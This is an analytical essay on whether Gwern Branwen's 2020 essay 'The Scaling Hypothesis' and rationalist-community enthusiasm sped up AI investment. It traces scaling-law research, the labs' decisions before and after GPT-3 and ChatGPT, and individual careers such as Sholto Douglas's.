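# Did Gwern's "The Scaling Hypothesis" and rationalist enthusiasm speed up AI investment?

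## What the essay said and what its critics charge

In 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published *The Scaling Hypothesis* on his website. The essay is about GPT-3, a language model that the AI company OpenAI had announced that May. Gwern took GPT-3 as evidence that neural networks become more intelligent mainly by becoming larger, and added that almost no organisation with the money to act on this idea believed it. AI companies have since spent very large sums on larger networks. Some people who think advanced AI is dangerous argue that anyone who spread the idea did harm by bringing that spending forward. Defenders reply that the laboratories that mattered already knew about the idea.

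Gwern was a regular of the rationalist community, the people and institutions that grew up around the web forum LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. Many of them worry that AI could escape human control. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, the transcript of an August 2024 conversation, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes Gwern as someone who has "deeply influenced the people building AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do more or less any mental work a person can). Patel was introducing a guest, and he doesn't name any of the people he means.

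### What Gwern saw in GPT-3

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means adjusting them repeatedly so that the network makes fewer mistakes. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of a text, using text from the internet. Yet when a user typed in a few examples of a new task, such as translating, unscrambling anagrams or doing some arithmetic, GPT-3 could often continue the task, though nobody had built in that ability.

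The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent when they get enough parameters, data and computing power. In 2020, most researchers thought the hard part was finding the right algorithms. Gwern's case for the hypothesis rests on the errors a network still makes as it learns to predict text. He measures these in bits per character, with numbers he offers only as illustration. Random guessing scores 8. A network that has learned how common each letter is scores about 5, and one that can spell scores 3 or 4. At around 2, the sentences start to make sense. He estimates that people score about 0.7. The last errors to disappear are rare and difficult, such as forgetting that a character died ten sentences ago or expecting ice cream to melt in a freezer. Gwern argues that a network has to understand what it is reading about to stop making them.

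Gwern had known this argument for years but had never found it convincing. It seemed to him like a magic trick, since many methods could achieve intelligence in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. He told Patel that he had read the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and thought it ludicrous that powerful computers would somehow produce the right algorithm. His doubt weakened over a decade as networks grew larger and more capable. He saw GPT-3 as "the crucial test", because if scaling were bogus, such a large jump in size should have produced something dull. The GPT-3 paper astonished him, but on Twitter he found people complaining that the model did not even set records. "That made me so angry I had to write all this up," he said.

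### Why a scaling law is an argument for spending

A scaling law is a measured formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data or training compute grows. (Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model.) OpenAI's researchers had published such laws before GPT-3 came out, and the GPT-3 paper extended them. Gwern used the one for compute:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

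Loss is the model's average prediction error. C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, and one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.73. With a thousand times as much compute, it gives about 1.24, or 28% less.

The exponent is tiny, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%, and multiplying it by ten lowers it by about 10%. But each further doubling or tenfold increase lowers the loss by the same percentage, and GPT-3 had landed close to where the formula for much smaller models put it. Someone who funds a larger model can therefore work out beforehand roughly how much lower the error will be and what the computers will cost. This is unusual in research, and a search for better algorithms doesn't allow a similar estimate.

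The formula does not show what a lower error is good for. Gwern asked what another cut of about 30% would bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained from its improvement over GPT-2. He answered "I don't know", and he knew of nobody who did. The scaling law predicted what it would take to lower the error, and the scaling hypothesis added the claim that lower error would lead to intelligence. Anyone could check the law, which was a published measurement, but the hypothesis was a matter of judgement, so an essayist might change a reader's mind about it.

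In a footnote, Gwern extrapolated the scaling trend to human-level performance, which he called irresponsible. He guessed that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a person. By the scaling formula, closing that gap would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost around $10 trillion in 2020. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would reach that level in 2027. If developers instead waited while costs halved every 16 months, the price would fall to about $1 billion in 2038.

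### Cheap, and nobody buying

Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, which was extravagant for machine learning but which he called cheap by the standards of science, commerce, the military or government. He wrote that models with trillions of parameters might need budgets of $10 million to $100 million, and that scaling GPT-3 up a hundredfold would cost at most a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. The amount of computing was also unremarkable, since on his chart GPT-3 used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go. He concluded that there was a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power was affordable than anyone was yet using to train a model.

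Gwern also tried to explain why nobody else had built a GPT-3. He wrote of DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, that "they have the hardware, they have the budgets, they have the people", but he thought they lacked belief in scaling. In his account, Google Brain was too practical to speculate on it, while DeepMind expected to work out the brain's methods one module at a time and to apply large amounts of computing power to each only once it had found it. He considered most other Western laboratories uninterested and was unsure about the Chinese companies. OpenAI had less money than Google and was making a start-up's bet on a truth he called a secret. Competitors could copy the work fairly easily if they wished, he argued, but they lacked "the courage of their convictions". He opened this discussion with a remark by Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, to the effect that the ideas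 had all been there and only conviction had been missing.

Gwern inferred this from outside the companies, based on the scorn for scaling on machine-learning Twitter and the absence of models comparable to GPT-3. By late October 2020, nobody had published a comparable model, other than GPT-3 itself, that was larger than Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's. He wondered whether Google was already working on a rival to GPT-4.

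In the essay's abstract, Gwern also judged it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies, let alone start an "arms race". Further down, he asked whether GPT-3 would set off a race towards models a hundred times its size, trained on video and robotics as well as text. An editor's note after that question, dated October 19, 2025, reads "Roughly, yes." The race came, though Gwern had not expected it. His forecast suggests that he wasn't trying to attract investors, since he didn't expect many organisations to listen, but it is little evidence of what started the race.

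### Wiener's secret

A longer passage from *The Human Use of Human Beings*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, appears beside Sutskever's remark. Wiener held that the only secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built, and that the United States gave this away by using it. He argued that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer attacks it differently and "is already some 50% of his way toward that answer." Because many countries have able scientists and good laboratories, Wiener thought that once they all knew something was possible, others would achieve it on their own within a few years.

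Anyone who wants to accuse Gwern could hardly find a better text than the one he chose himself. It describes an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Here the information is only that something works, not a blueprint for building it, so even an essay with no code or new experiments could be hazardous in this way.

But Wiener's reasoning, applied strictly, implicates OpenAI. The counterpart of the bomb's explosion was GPT-3, together with a paper that gave its size, training method and scaling curves. Gwern revealed nothing that OpenAI had kept back. If he gave anything away, it was an interpretation of a public result that, by his own account, most experts had seen and dismissed. Unlike the bomb, GPT-3 perhaps needed someone to explain its significance, and the case against the essay depends on how much it did.

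### When people could have read it

The essay could only have influenced investment made after it appeared, and its date is not straightforward. A bibliographic record dates *The scaling hypothesis* to May 28, 2020, the same day the GPT-3 paper went online, according to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern's follow-up of May 2022. The text seems to have circulated first as part of a newsletter. Gwern's *May 2020 News* lists "GPT-3 scaling, implications, deep theory" among its contents, and LessWrong carried the issue as *May Gwern.net newsletter w/ GPT-3 commentary*.

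Gwern then kept revising the essay for months. The forecast about an arms race mentions people trying GPT-3 live, which OpenAI first allowed in the summer. The attack on Google Brain and DeepMind contains the phrase "a quarter year on from GPT-3", which dates it to late August at the earliest, and the discussion ends with a count of rival models as of October 26. One footnote dates from December, and an appendix discusses systems from 2022. The passages most relevant to the charge, which say that rivals had the money but lacked the nerve, therefore took their present form between late summer and autumn. They may have been written too late to influence a decision made in June 2020.

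### The charge

*Just Pivot to AI*, a post published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, makes the charge most bluntly. It appeared on the forum of effective altruism and on LessWrong, where it was titled *Just Pivot to AI: The secret is out*. Effective altruism is a movement for doing the most good with given resources. It overlaps with the rationalist community and funds much AI safety work. The post's writer calls scaling a "Thielian secret", after the investor Peter Thiel, who advises founders to build companies on important truths that few other people accept. The writer concedes that the evidence for scaling had been public for years, but says that DeepMind had still expected to need fundamental advances and that Facebook's AI researchers were convinced only after ChatGPT. Until then, the writer argues, doing anything that might convince more people was "extremely risky,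 and imo very unethical". The writer had therefore told people not to work on AI, since even a harmless project might convince others if it was impressive.

The post includes the obvious reply that the secret was plain to see, or that OpenAI was going to convince everyone anyway. The writer answers that there had been some hope of OpenAI becoming less reckless. This answer is weak because it assumes both that OpenAI might have stopped demonstrating scaling and that other people's talk would have done the damage in the meantime.

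The post's own chronology is another problem for the charge. If published evidence and two and a half years of argument did not persuade Facebook's researchers, but a popular product then did, writing seems to be a weak way to persuade a large company. Critics can still argue that essays persuade individuals, a few of whom later end up in positions to influence investment. That may well be true, but it is a smaller charge, and supporting it requires naming those people.

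*Just Pivot to AI* mentions neither Gwern nor his essay. The accusation against the essay in particular is thinly documented, and a strong version of it has to combine the post's ethics with the essay's contents. It would go roughly like this. In 2020 the evidence for scaling was public, but most of those who could afford to act on it did not believe it. Gwern gave them reasons to believe, in memorable prose, with a formula and a price, and he told the richest laboratories that they were about to be overtaken. Greater belief led to more spending, so AI systems gained dangerous capabilities sooner and people working on safety had less time.

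Much of this depends on whether Gwern was right that the laboratories lacked conviction about scaling. If he was, his essay offered them something valuable. If they were already convinced, he was wrong about them and they learned nothing new from it. His defenders therefore cannot easily praise him for seeing something the laboratories missed and also excuse him on the grounds that they already believed it.

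Rationalists disagreed about scaling. In late May 2020, nostalgebraist called the model "just a bigger GPT-2" in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, which also appeared on LessWrong. In a 2022 follow-up, Gwern recalled the post's title as the consensus at the time. In November 2021, nostalgebraist wrote in *larger language models may disappoint you* that nearly everybody was either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough.

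Gwern wrote of the essay, "I myself regularly feel bad about it!", but he did not mention investment or say that the essay had sped anything up. The remark appears in the comments under *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, a LessWrong announcement, in an argument about whether writers on the forum should care how their words make readers feel. Gwern thought that he would have written nothing of major value if he had cared much about that. He said that anyone who could read *The Scaling Hypothesis* without feeling bad had something wrong with them, and that feeling bad about it was not a bad thing. In a later comment he explained that the essay delivered bad news and that he had made much of it rude on purpose. He also called it "effective", so he evidently believes that it changed some minds.

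### What it would mean to have sped things up

Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier something happened than it would have without a given cause. Suppose an engineer reads the essay and persuades her company to start a $50 million training run in March. If she hadn't read it, the company would have started the same run in September, after seeing a competitor's results. The essay then brought the run forward by six months. If the company would have started in March anyway, the acceleration is zero, even if she credits the essay. Testimony that a text was influential is therefore not enough to establish acceleration. That also requires a guess about what would have happened without the text, since nobody could observe it.

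Writing could have influenced AI investment in three ways, each of which calls for different evidence. It could have told the people who set laboratories' budgets something they did not know, which can be tested by looking at what the laboratories had read, built and paid for before the summer of 2020. It could have persuaded individuals to change jobs or start projects, though it is hard to tell whether somebody else would soon have done the same work. Or the community around the writing could have helped to found and fund AI companies through introductions, early money and a shared conviction that AI was going to matter enormously. This third route hardly involves Gwern's essay, since several of those companies are older than it is.

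## What the labs already knew and what moved their money

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, so an essay about GPT-3 cannot have persuaded OpenAI to build it. Much of what did persuade OpenAI was public, and its rivals could have read it too.

### OpenAI before the essay

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu published the first large study of scaling laws, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, in 2017. They trained neural networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, roughly doubling the amount of data each time. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips. In all four areas, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponent for translation was about −0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by between 8% and 9%. A better network design lowered the error at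 every data size, but did not make it fall faster in proportion as data was added. They concluded that the search for new designs often depended on "unreliable epiphany", and that adding data and computing power was a less risky way to improve.

Few people seem to have acted on this. Gwern Branwen told Patel that the paper should have been the most important of its year but "sort of got forgotten" while everyone discussed AlphaZero and the Transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. So a given lab may not have taken in the evidence, even though it was public in 2017.

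OpenAI's founders had independently reached a similar view. Some of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which a federal jury in Oakland heard in spring 2026. According to testimony in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026), an early success led the founders to realise that they would "need a big computer", comparable to the human brain, to get any further, and they began discussing how to pay for one. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* dates their talks about a for-profit subsidiary to 2017, when they were looking for enough money to compete with Google. They considered giving Musk a majority interest but could not agree, and he left the board in early 2018.

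Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI then and now runs its competitor Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he made the case for computing power in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which covered robotics and game-playing as well as language. He also remembered that GPT-1 had just come out, but it was released in June 2018, so his date may be a year early. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said that he and a group of colleagues who later founded Anthropic with him recognized scaling laws in 2019 and 2020. The two accounts are compatible if the hunch came first and the measurements later. Whether he wrote the document in 2017 or 2018, he held the view well before Gwern's essay.

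OpenAI was public about its interest in computing power. In *AI and compute* (2018), it reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute had therefore grown by a factor of more than 300,000, while doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold increase.

Microsoft's decision to invest is better documented than any of this. GeekWire describes a confidential memo from June 2019, an exhibit in the trial, in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, asked the board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Scott warned that Google had gained a lead by training AI on systems it had built for itself. The founders and Amodei gave their accounts years later and may like to think they were early. Scott and Hood wrote at the time and had to persuade a board to spend money. They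 did so partly by raising fear of a competitor, a year before the essay was published.

The last piece of evidence before GPT-3 was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), published in January 2020 by a team mostly at OpenAI. The team trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or compute. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, while making a network of the same size deeper or wider changed it by only a few percent. They also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and stop training well before it stops improving. The paper came close to recommending a model like GPT-3, and it was public four months before GPT-3 appeared.

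Microsoft's larger payments did come after the essay. GeekWire lists an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020 and a $10 billion investment in 2023, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) puts the total through early 2023 at about $13 billion. The trial also suggests a possible motive for these. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, an internal email recorded chief executive Satya Nadella's fear that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’*. By then Microsoft had been OpenAI's partner for almost three years, so it hardly needed an outsider to explain what the models could do.

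### Google and DeepMind

Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, wrote his memo in 2019 believing Google was ahead. Gwern thought in 2020 that Google was asleep, and both could be right. Google's researchers had invented the Transformer, and about half a year after GPT-2 they had built T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, several times GPT-2's size. They knew that larger models did better, but Google had not spent as much as it could afford to find out how far that improvement would continue.

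DeepMind had objections to language models. In UX Magazine's extract from *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's book about the company, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and leads DeepMind, explains why he was slow to see their importance. He believed that a system could not learn what a glass weighs by reading about it, and would need a body or a simulated world to act in. The company's business plan had listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among mistaken but influential hypotheses. Hassabis had also assumed that human behaviour was far too varied for any collection of text to cover. He told Mallaby that he had expected a model trained on the whole internet to be pathetic, but that it wasn't.

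*Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, dates DeepMind's underestimate of scaling laws to around 2019. It quotes Mallaby's account of how Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". Gwern seems to have been right about DeepMind. But Hassabis had doubts even though he knew about the curves, and by his own account he changed his mind because of results, which more talk about the curves would not have provided.

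DeepMind also moved faster than Gwern could see from outside. When he counted rival models on October 26, 2020, he found none of GPT-3's size, but DeepMind was probably already preparing one. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, December 2021) presented Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Its documentation dates the model to December 2020 and says that the team collected web text in November 2020 and the whole dataset over several months of that year. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), training Gopher took about 5,800 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3.

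These dates leave little room for the essay to have mattered. Gwern's criticism of DeepMind was circulating on LessWrong by the summer, and DeepMind probably decided to build Gopher between June and October. For the essay to have made the difference, someone with influence at DeepMind would have had to be unpersuaded by GPT-3 and then persuaded by Gwern within a few months. GPT-3 alone is the simpler explanation. Rae and colleagues cite the scaling laws as predicting gains from size and GPT-3 as realising them. However, citations don't reliably show why a project began, and Gwern himself complained to Patel that papers don't give the true origins of their ideas. DeepMind's public announcement, *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), introduces Gopher by calling language "a fundamental part of being human", which differs from the old business plan but doesn't explain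 the change.

### A handful of years

In 2020, people on LessWrong were already arguing about how much difference OpenAI made. One participant defended the company, saying that spending heavily on compute now would use up the hardware overhang and leave fewer surprises for later. Another asked what would happen if the speed-up itself led to AGI. The defender replied that stopping OpenAI would not slow things for long, because companies like Nvidia and Microsoft would be a few years behind at most. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG mostly to test its training software. The defender expected such companies to keep enlarging their models because larger models made better products, whether or not anyone there had a theory of intelligence.

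Gwern did not dispute the figure of a few years, but argued that those years decided who got there first and made up a large part of the time remaining if AGI was near. As a precedent, he cited AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. It needed only about $1,000 of computing hardware, and many companies could have built something like it years earlier, but none had. The reply was that it is hard to convince people without results, and that by 2020 the field had plenty.

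This exchange suggests an upper limit on the essay's effect. If large models would have arrived a few years later without OpenAI's entire scaling programme, the absence of one commentary on that programme would have delayed them much less. The estimate is only a guess by forum participants, but Gwern, who had more reason than most to think OpenAI exceptional, did not propose a longer delay.

The complaint about publicity also dates from that year. Gwern had posted an early version of the attack on Google and DeepMind as a forum comment, and one reader doubted that it should get much attention because it was in effect a persuasive essay telling other groups to compete with OpenAI. Another replied that technology executives could work out for themselves that a competitor had something they lacked. The first reader answered that realizing this was not enough, since carmakers had long been able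 to see that electric cars were coming and had still been slow to switch. That is a fair point, but it is also evidence against the essay's influence, because a forum comment is unlikely to hurry large companies that are slow to act on what they can plainly see.

### Who joined in

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern proposed a test of whether attitudes were changing. He would watch whether organisations beyond "the usual suspects" took up scaling. His list of suspects was already long, and included Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce, Google, DeepMind, Facebook and the volunteer group EleutherAI. These are some of the main models of GPT-3's size or larger that other developers made public over the next two years:

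| Model | Developer | Parameters | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 billion | April 2021 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | August 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | October 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | April 2022 |
| OPT | Meta (formerly Facebook) | 175 billion | May 2022 |

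The table leaves out some models with more parameters. Tech Brew's *DeepMind releases trio of papers on large language models* (2021) mentions models from Google and Alibaba with between one and ten trillion parameters. Developers could reach these sizes with a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text and so needs much less compute than using the whole network would.

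By Gwern's test, attitudes changed within a year. The first three companies in the table, from China, South Korea and Israel, were not on his list. It is hard to credit the essay with this change. Huawei and Naver had a commercial reason to build their own models, for Chinese and Korean respectively, because GPT-3 worked best in English. Baidu had published on scaling before almost anyone. The essay, written in English and posted on a personal website, could have reached people at these companies, but its influence isn't needed to explain the order of events.

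Meta is the strangest case. In a 2022 LessWrong comment, Gwern was puzzled that the company kept buying hardware and did its most interesting research with large models while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, scoffed at scaling. *Just Pivot to AI* claims that Facebook's researchers needed ChatGPT to convince them, but Meta had released OPT, a model as large as GPT-3, six months before ChatGPT. Perhaps the researchers did need ChatGPT to convince them of the full hypothesis, but Meta evidently did not have to believe that scaling leads to general intelligence before paying for a large model.

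Google, DeepMind and Meta all knew by 2020 that larger models made fewer errors, but at least some of their leaders doubted that building them was the way to AGI. An essay could have influenced only their views on AGI, and the companies could build much larger models without settling that question.

In 2021 Gwern observed that companies had been imitating GPT-3 and catching up to it, but that nobody had made a hundredfold jump beyond it like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He took this as a sign that no relevant company truly believed in scaling. If he was right, more than a year of his own advocacy had not convinced them.

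### ChatGPT

In May 2022, Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that DeepMind and Google Brain were now prioritising scaling, that several organisations had their own versions of GPT-3, and that large hardware purchases by Facebook, Google and DeepMind were about to come into use. He expected $10 million training runs to become an ordinary operating expense. But he still called scaling "a minority paradigm", and thought that the overwhelming majority of deep learning researchers had no interest in it and that many were extremely hostile to it.

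He also predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and he described it as a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the large companies into dropping their restraint. He had used the same phrase in 2020, when he wondered whether GPT-3 would prompt any organisation to invest aggressively, but he later said ChatGPT was what had this effect. By his account, nobody inside or outside OpenAI saw it coming. ChatGPT's underlying model was only somewhat better than one OpenAI already had, and the main novelty was a convenient web page.

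Google reacted quickly. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain with DeepMind and, as Gwern tells it, ordered DeepMind to concentrate on a competitor to ChatGPT, which became Gemini. *Book review: The Infinity Machine* quotes Hassabis telling Mallaby, five months after ChatGPT's release, that "This is wartime". According to the review, OpenAI had itself rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. From the 2017 talks about competing with Google onwards, companies spent or hurried because of what they thought another company was doing.

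### What the totals can show

The largest training runs did not at first grow faster after 2020, though one might expect them to have done so if the essay or the wider talk about scaling had set off a rush that year. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* estimated that the compute of the largest runs grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when OpenAI's earlier trend would have given about ten. Some of this slowdown comes from the choice of dates. The earlier series ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used an unusually large amount of compute, so growth looks steep before it and flat after it. A fit to the whole decade from 2012 to 2022 gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, and neither calculation shows a surge after May 2020.

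The timing of investment in AI fits ChatGPT far better than it fits anything published in 2020. Private investment in AI did more than double in 2021, to about $93.5 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics. But start-ups of every kind raised money easily that year, and the index counts driverless cars and medical software along with language models. The total fell by about a quarter in 2022 and slipped again in 2023. Investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion.

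A jump in investment in 2023 is good evidence that ChatGPT, or something else at about that time, led people to spend more. It doesn't show who was already prepared to spend or why, and some of those people may have been reading Gwern since 2020. A jump in the summer of 2020 would not have shown whether the essay had an effect either, because it followed GPT-3 so closely that no annual series could separate the two. Small effects would also be undetectable in the totals. If someone at DeepMind read the essay and Gopher started three months earlier as a result, the essay would have sped up that project, but the AI Index figures would be the same.

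## Whom the essay persuaded and how much difference they could make

Gwern's essay might have influenced individual careers even if its effect was too small to appear in investment totals. The clearest case is Sholto Douglas, an engineer who worked on Google's Gemini models and credited the essay in a 2024 conversation with Patel, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*.

### From the essay to a job at Google

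Douglas had studied robotics, failed to get into the graduate programmes he wanted, and become a consultant at McKinsey. He did his own research from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m., and for at least six hours a day at weekends. It was mostly about robots until he read *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he said left him "completely scaling-pilled". He decided that solving robotics meant scaling up large multimodal models, which learn from images and other data as well as text.

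To try this, Douglas got a grant of computing time from a Google programme that lends its AI chips to outside researchers. He then asked questions online about how to train large models on them efficiently. James Bradbury, who worked at Google, noticed the questions because he thought he already knew everyone in the world who was asking them. Bradbury looked at the robotics work on Douglas's blog and got in touch. Google hired Douglas, as he later understood it, as an experiment in pairing a very enthusiastic newcomer with some of its best engineers. Patel quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown as saying that Douglas, after only a year and a half in the field, was one of the most important people behind Gemini's success. In a later episode, Patel introduced Douglas as a researcher at Anthropic.

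Douglas's testimony is credible because he named the text, said what he was working on before he read it and what he did next, and had no obvious reason to flatter Gwern. What he would have done otherwise is less clear. He already believed that AI was among the best ways to influence the future and was reading research papers every night, so he would probably have come across scaling before long. Patel remarked in the same conversation that people attribute their own careers to chance but assume that other people would have succeeded anyway. The other guest, Trenton Bricken, reached Anthropic through a chance meeting at a conference and guessed that he would otherwise have applied there at least a year later. A similar delay seems a reasonable guess for Douglas.

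Google would also have hired somebody else in Douglas's place. He said that thousands of its engineers could match him on a well-defined task, and that he had been useful because he chose important problems and persuaded colleagues to work on them. If that is right, he was hard to replace. But he probably affected how well Google spent its money more than how much it spent, since Google had its own reasons to pay for Gemini after ChatGPT came out.

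### Sharing the essay and spending money

Matt Clifford is a British start-up investor who helped the UK government organise its AI Safety Summit in 2023. In April of that year, he wrote on Twitter that he had "probably shared “The Scaling Hypothesis” more than any other post", according to a copy on upcarta, a site that collects recommendations. The same page lists an April 2022 recommendation from Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote a textbook on neural networks.

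Clifford's business was backing people who wanted to start companies, so some of the people he sent the essay to may well have been founders. But he did not say who received it, when he began sharing it or what anyone did after reading it. He was also writing five months after ChatGPT's release, when investors no longer needed an essay from 2020 to interest them in language models.

It is hard to find better evidence that the essay led to investment, such as a founder who started a company because of it, an investor who named a deal it influenced, or an internal company document that gave it as a reason to spend. Google did give Douglas computing time and a salary, but these were small expenses for the company, and the computing time came through an existing programme.

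Gwern told Patel that the influence of anyone outside the leading laboratories and a handful of key roles "rounds off to 0". He was talking about who could still shape AI in 2024, and he recommended writing as one of the few exceptions. Douglas's career suggests how writing might have influence, since a writer outside the laboratories can persuade someone who later joins one.

### The overhang post

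In July 2020, Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, made a similar argument on LessWrong in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, with more arithmetic about company budgets. He thought GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times as large at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

Jones thought GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so any of them could afford to spend $1 billion on a much larger model. Waymo, Google's sister company, was raising $2 billion at a time for driverless cars, which were much further from the market than language models. Jones thought companies would invest once executives stopped seeing language processing as blue-sky research and began to see it as only quarters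 away from making a profit.

Jones then considered what might stop them. He estimated that GPT-3 had needed chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so a project a hundred times as large would need a whole quarter's sales. A model a thousand times as large would need about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, which he thought a company could find. He was less sure that the scaling law would hold. OpenAI's researchers had expected it to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. Jones suspected that this limit came from the short passages of text in their experiments. One commenter replied that the estimate was very vague and that the true limit could be a hundred times higher.

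Other commenters argued about whether Google had any use for such a model. One doubted that many people there could approve a $15 million project, or that the market was big enough to justify it. Another answered that a better numerical summary of each web page and advertisement would be worth billions to Google's existing search business.

Jones's post was closer to an investment pitch than Gwern's essay was, and it spread beyond LessWrong. The technology news site Slashdot featured it on July 28, and it also drew attention on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers and start-up founders. A LessWrong moderator who selected the post for wider circulation had worried that it might encourage AI companies to scale up without concern for safety, but decided after talking to others that it added little risk. The moderator reasoned that many people in machine learning already held Jones's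 view, and that a clear statement of it could help people worried about safety to coordinate. The moderator also pointed out that the post had already spread widely, which was a reason not to worry about promoting it further but could not justify publishing it in the first place.

Jones's forecast was wrong. Nine months later, he called the post "shrill" and said that persuading the people with the budgets was apparently much harder than he had thought. He had also mistaken his own reaction to GPT-3 for a typical one. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to reorient their career towards AI safety, even in circles where he would have expected it. He later joined Anthropic, which does safety research but also trains some of the most capable models, so his career change could have advanced AI capabilities as well as safety.

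Jones credited GPT-3 with changing his mind. A commenter on his post wrote that "AI anxiety" first appeared in their diary on June 3, 2020, next to a link to Gwern's May newsletter. The commenter took Gwern's argument as a reason to worry, and complained that much AI safety work was aimed at hypothetical systems instead of the ones companies were building.

### A sceptic on the same forum

LessWrong readers learning about scaling would also have found a serious case against it. Nostalgebraist, who had called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2", later split the enthusiasts' argument into four steps and accepted the first three: developers would keep lowering the error by adding computing power and data; the improvement might continue until only the true randomness of text remained; and a model that had learned every pattern in human writing would have a large share of all human abilities.

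The fourth step, which nostalgebraist did not accept, was that models would get smarter fast enough to matter. Scaling would be urgent if a noticeable gain took ten times as much computing power and data, but nobody would live to see the gain if it took 10^100 times as much. According to nostalgebraist, who quoted Gwern at length as an example, enthusiasts were relying on the impression that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2.

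Nostalgebraist thought GPT-3's developers had measured its abilities badly. They had tested it mainly by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. On most tasks, it did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either the prompts failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do, or nearly all of its extra size had been wasted. Nostalgebraist expected larger models to be highly useful but "banal", and not smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. Later models have gone far beyond that, but size alone does not explain the improvement, because their developers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task.

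Nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed the essay by the time it appeared in November 2021. But an investor who relied on LessWrong for advice in those years would have had to choose between two well-argued positions.

### Building an open GPT-3

Some enthusiasts decided to build a large model themselves. EleutherAI began on a chat server in the summer of 2020, according to a history it wrote for its first anniversary. One member, Connor Leahy, saw a paper that made training very large models look almost feasible and joked about trying it. Another member replied "this but unironically". Leahy still had free access to Google's chips from an earlier attempt to copy GPT-2.

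The founders already had a low opinion of "scaling-deniers", and they wrote in their history that GPT-3 prompted the project. Gwern appears in that history only as a newcomer whom a member welcomes to the "wastelands" of some badly documented software. He was close to the group early on, but that is not evidence that his essay led them to start it.

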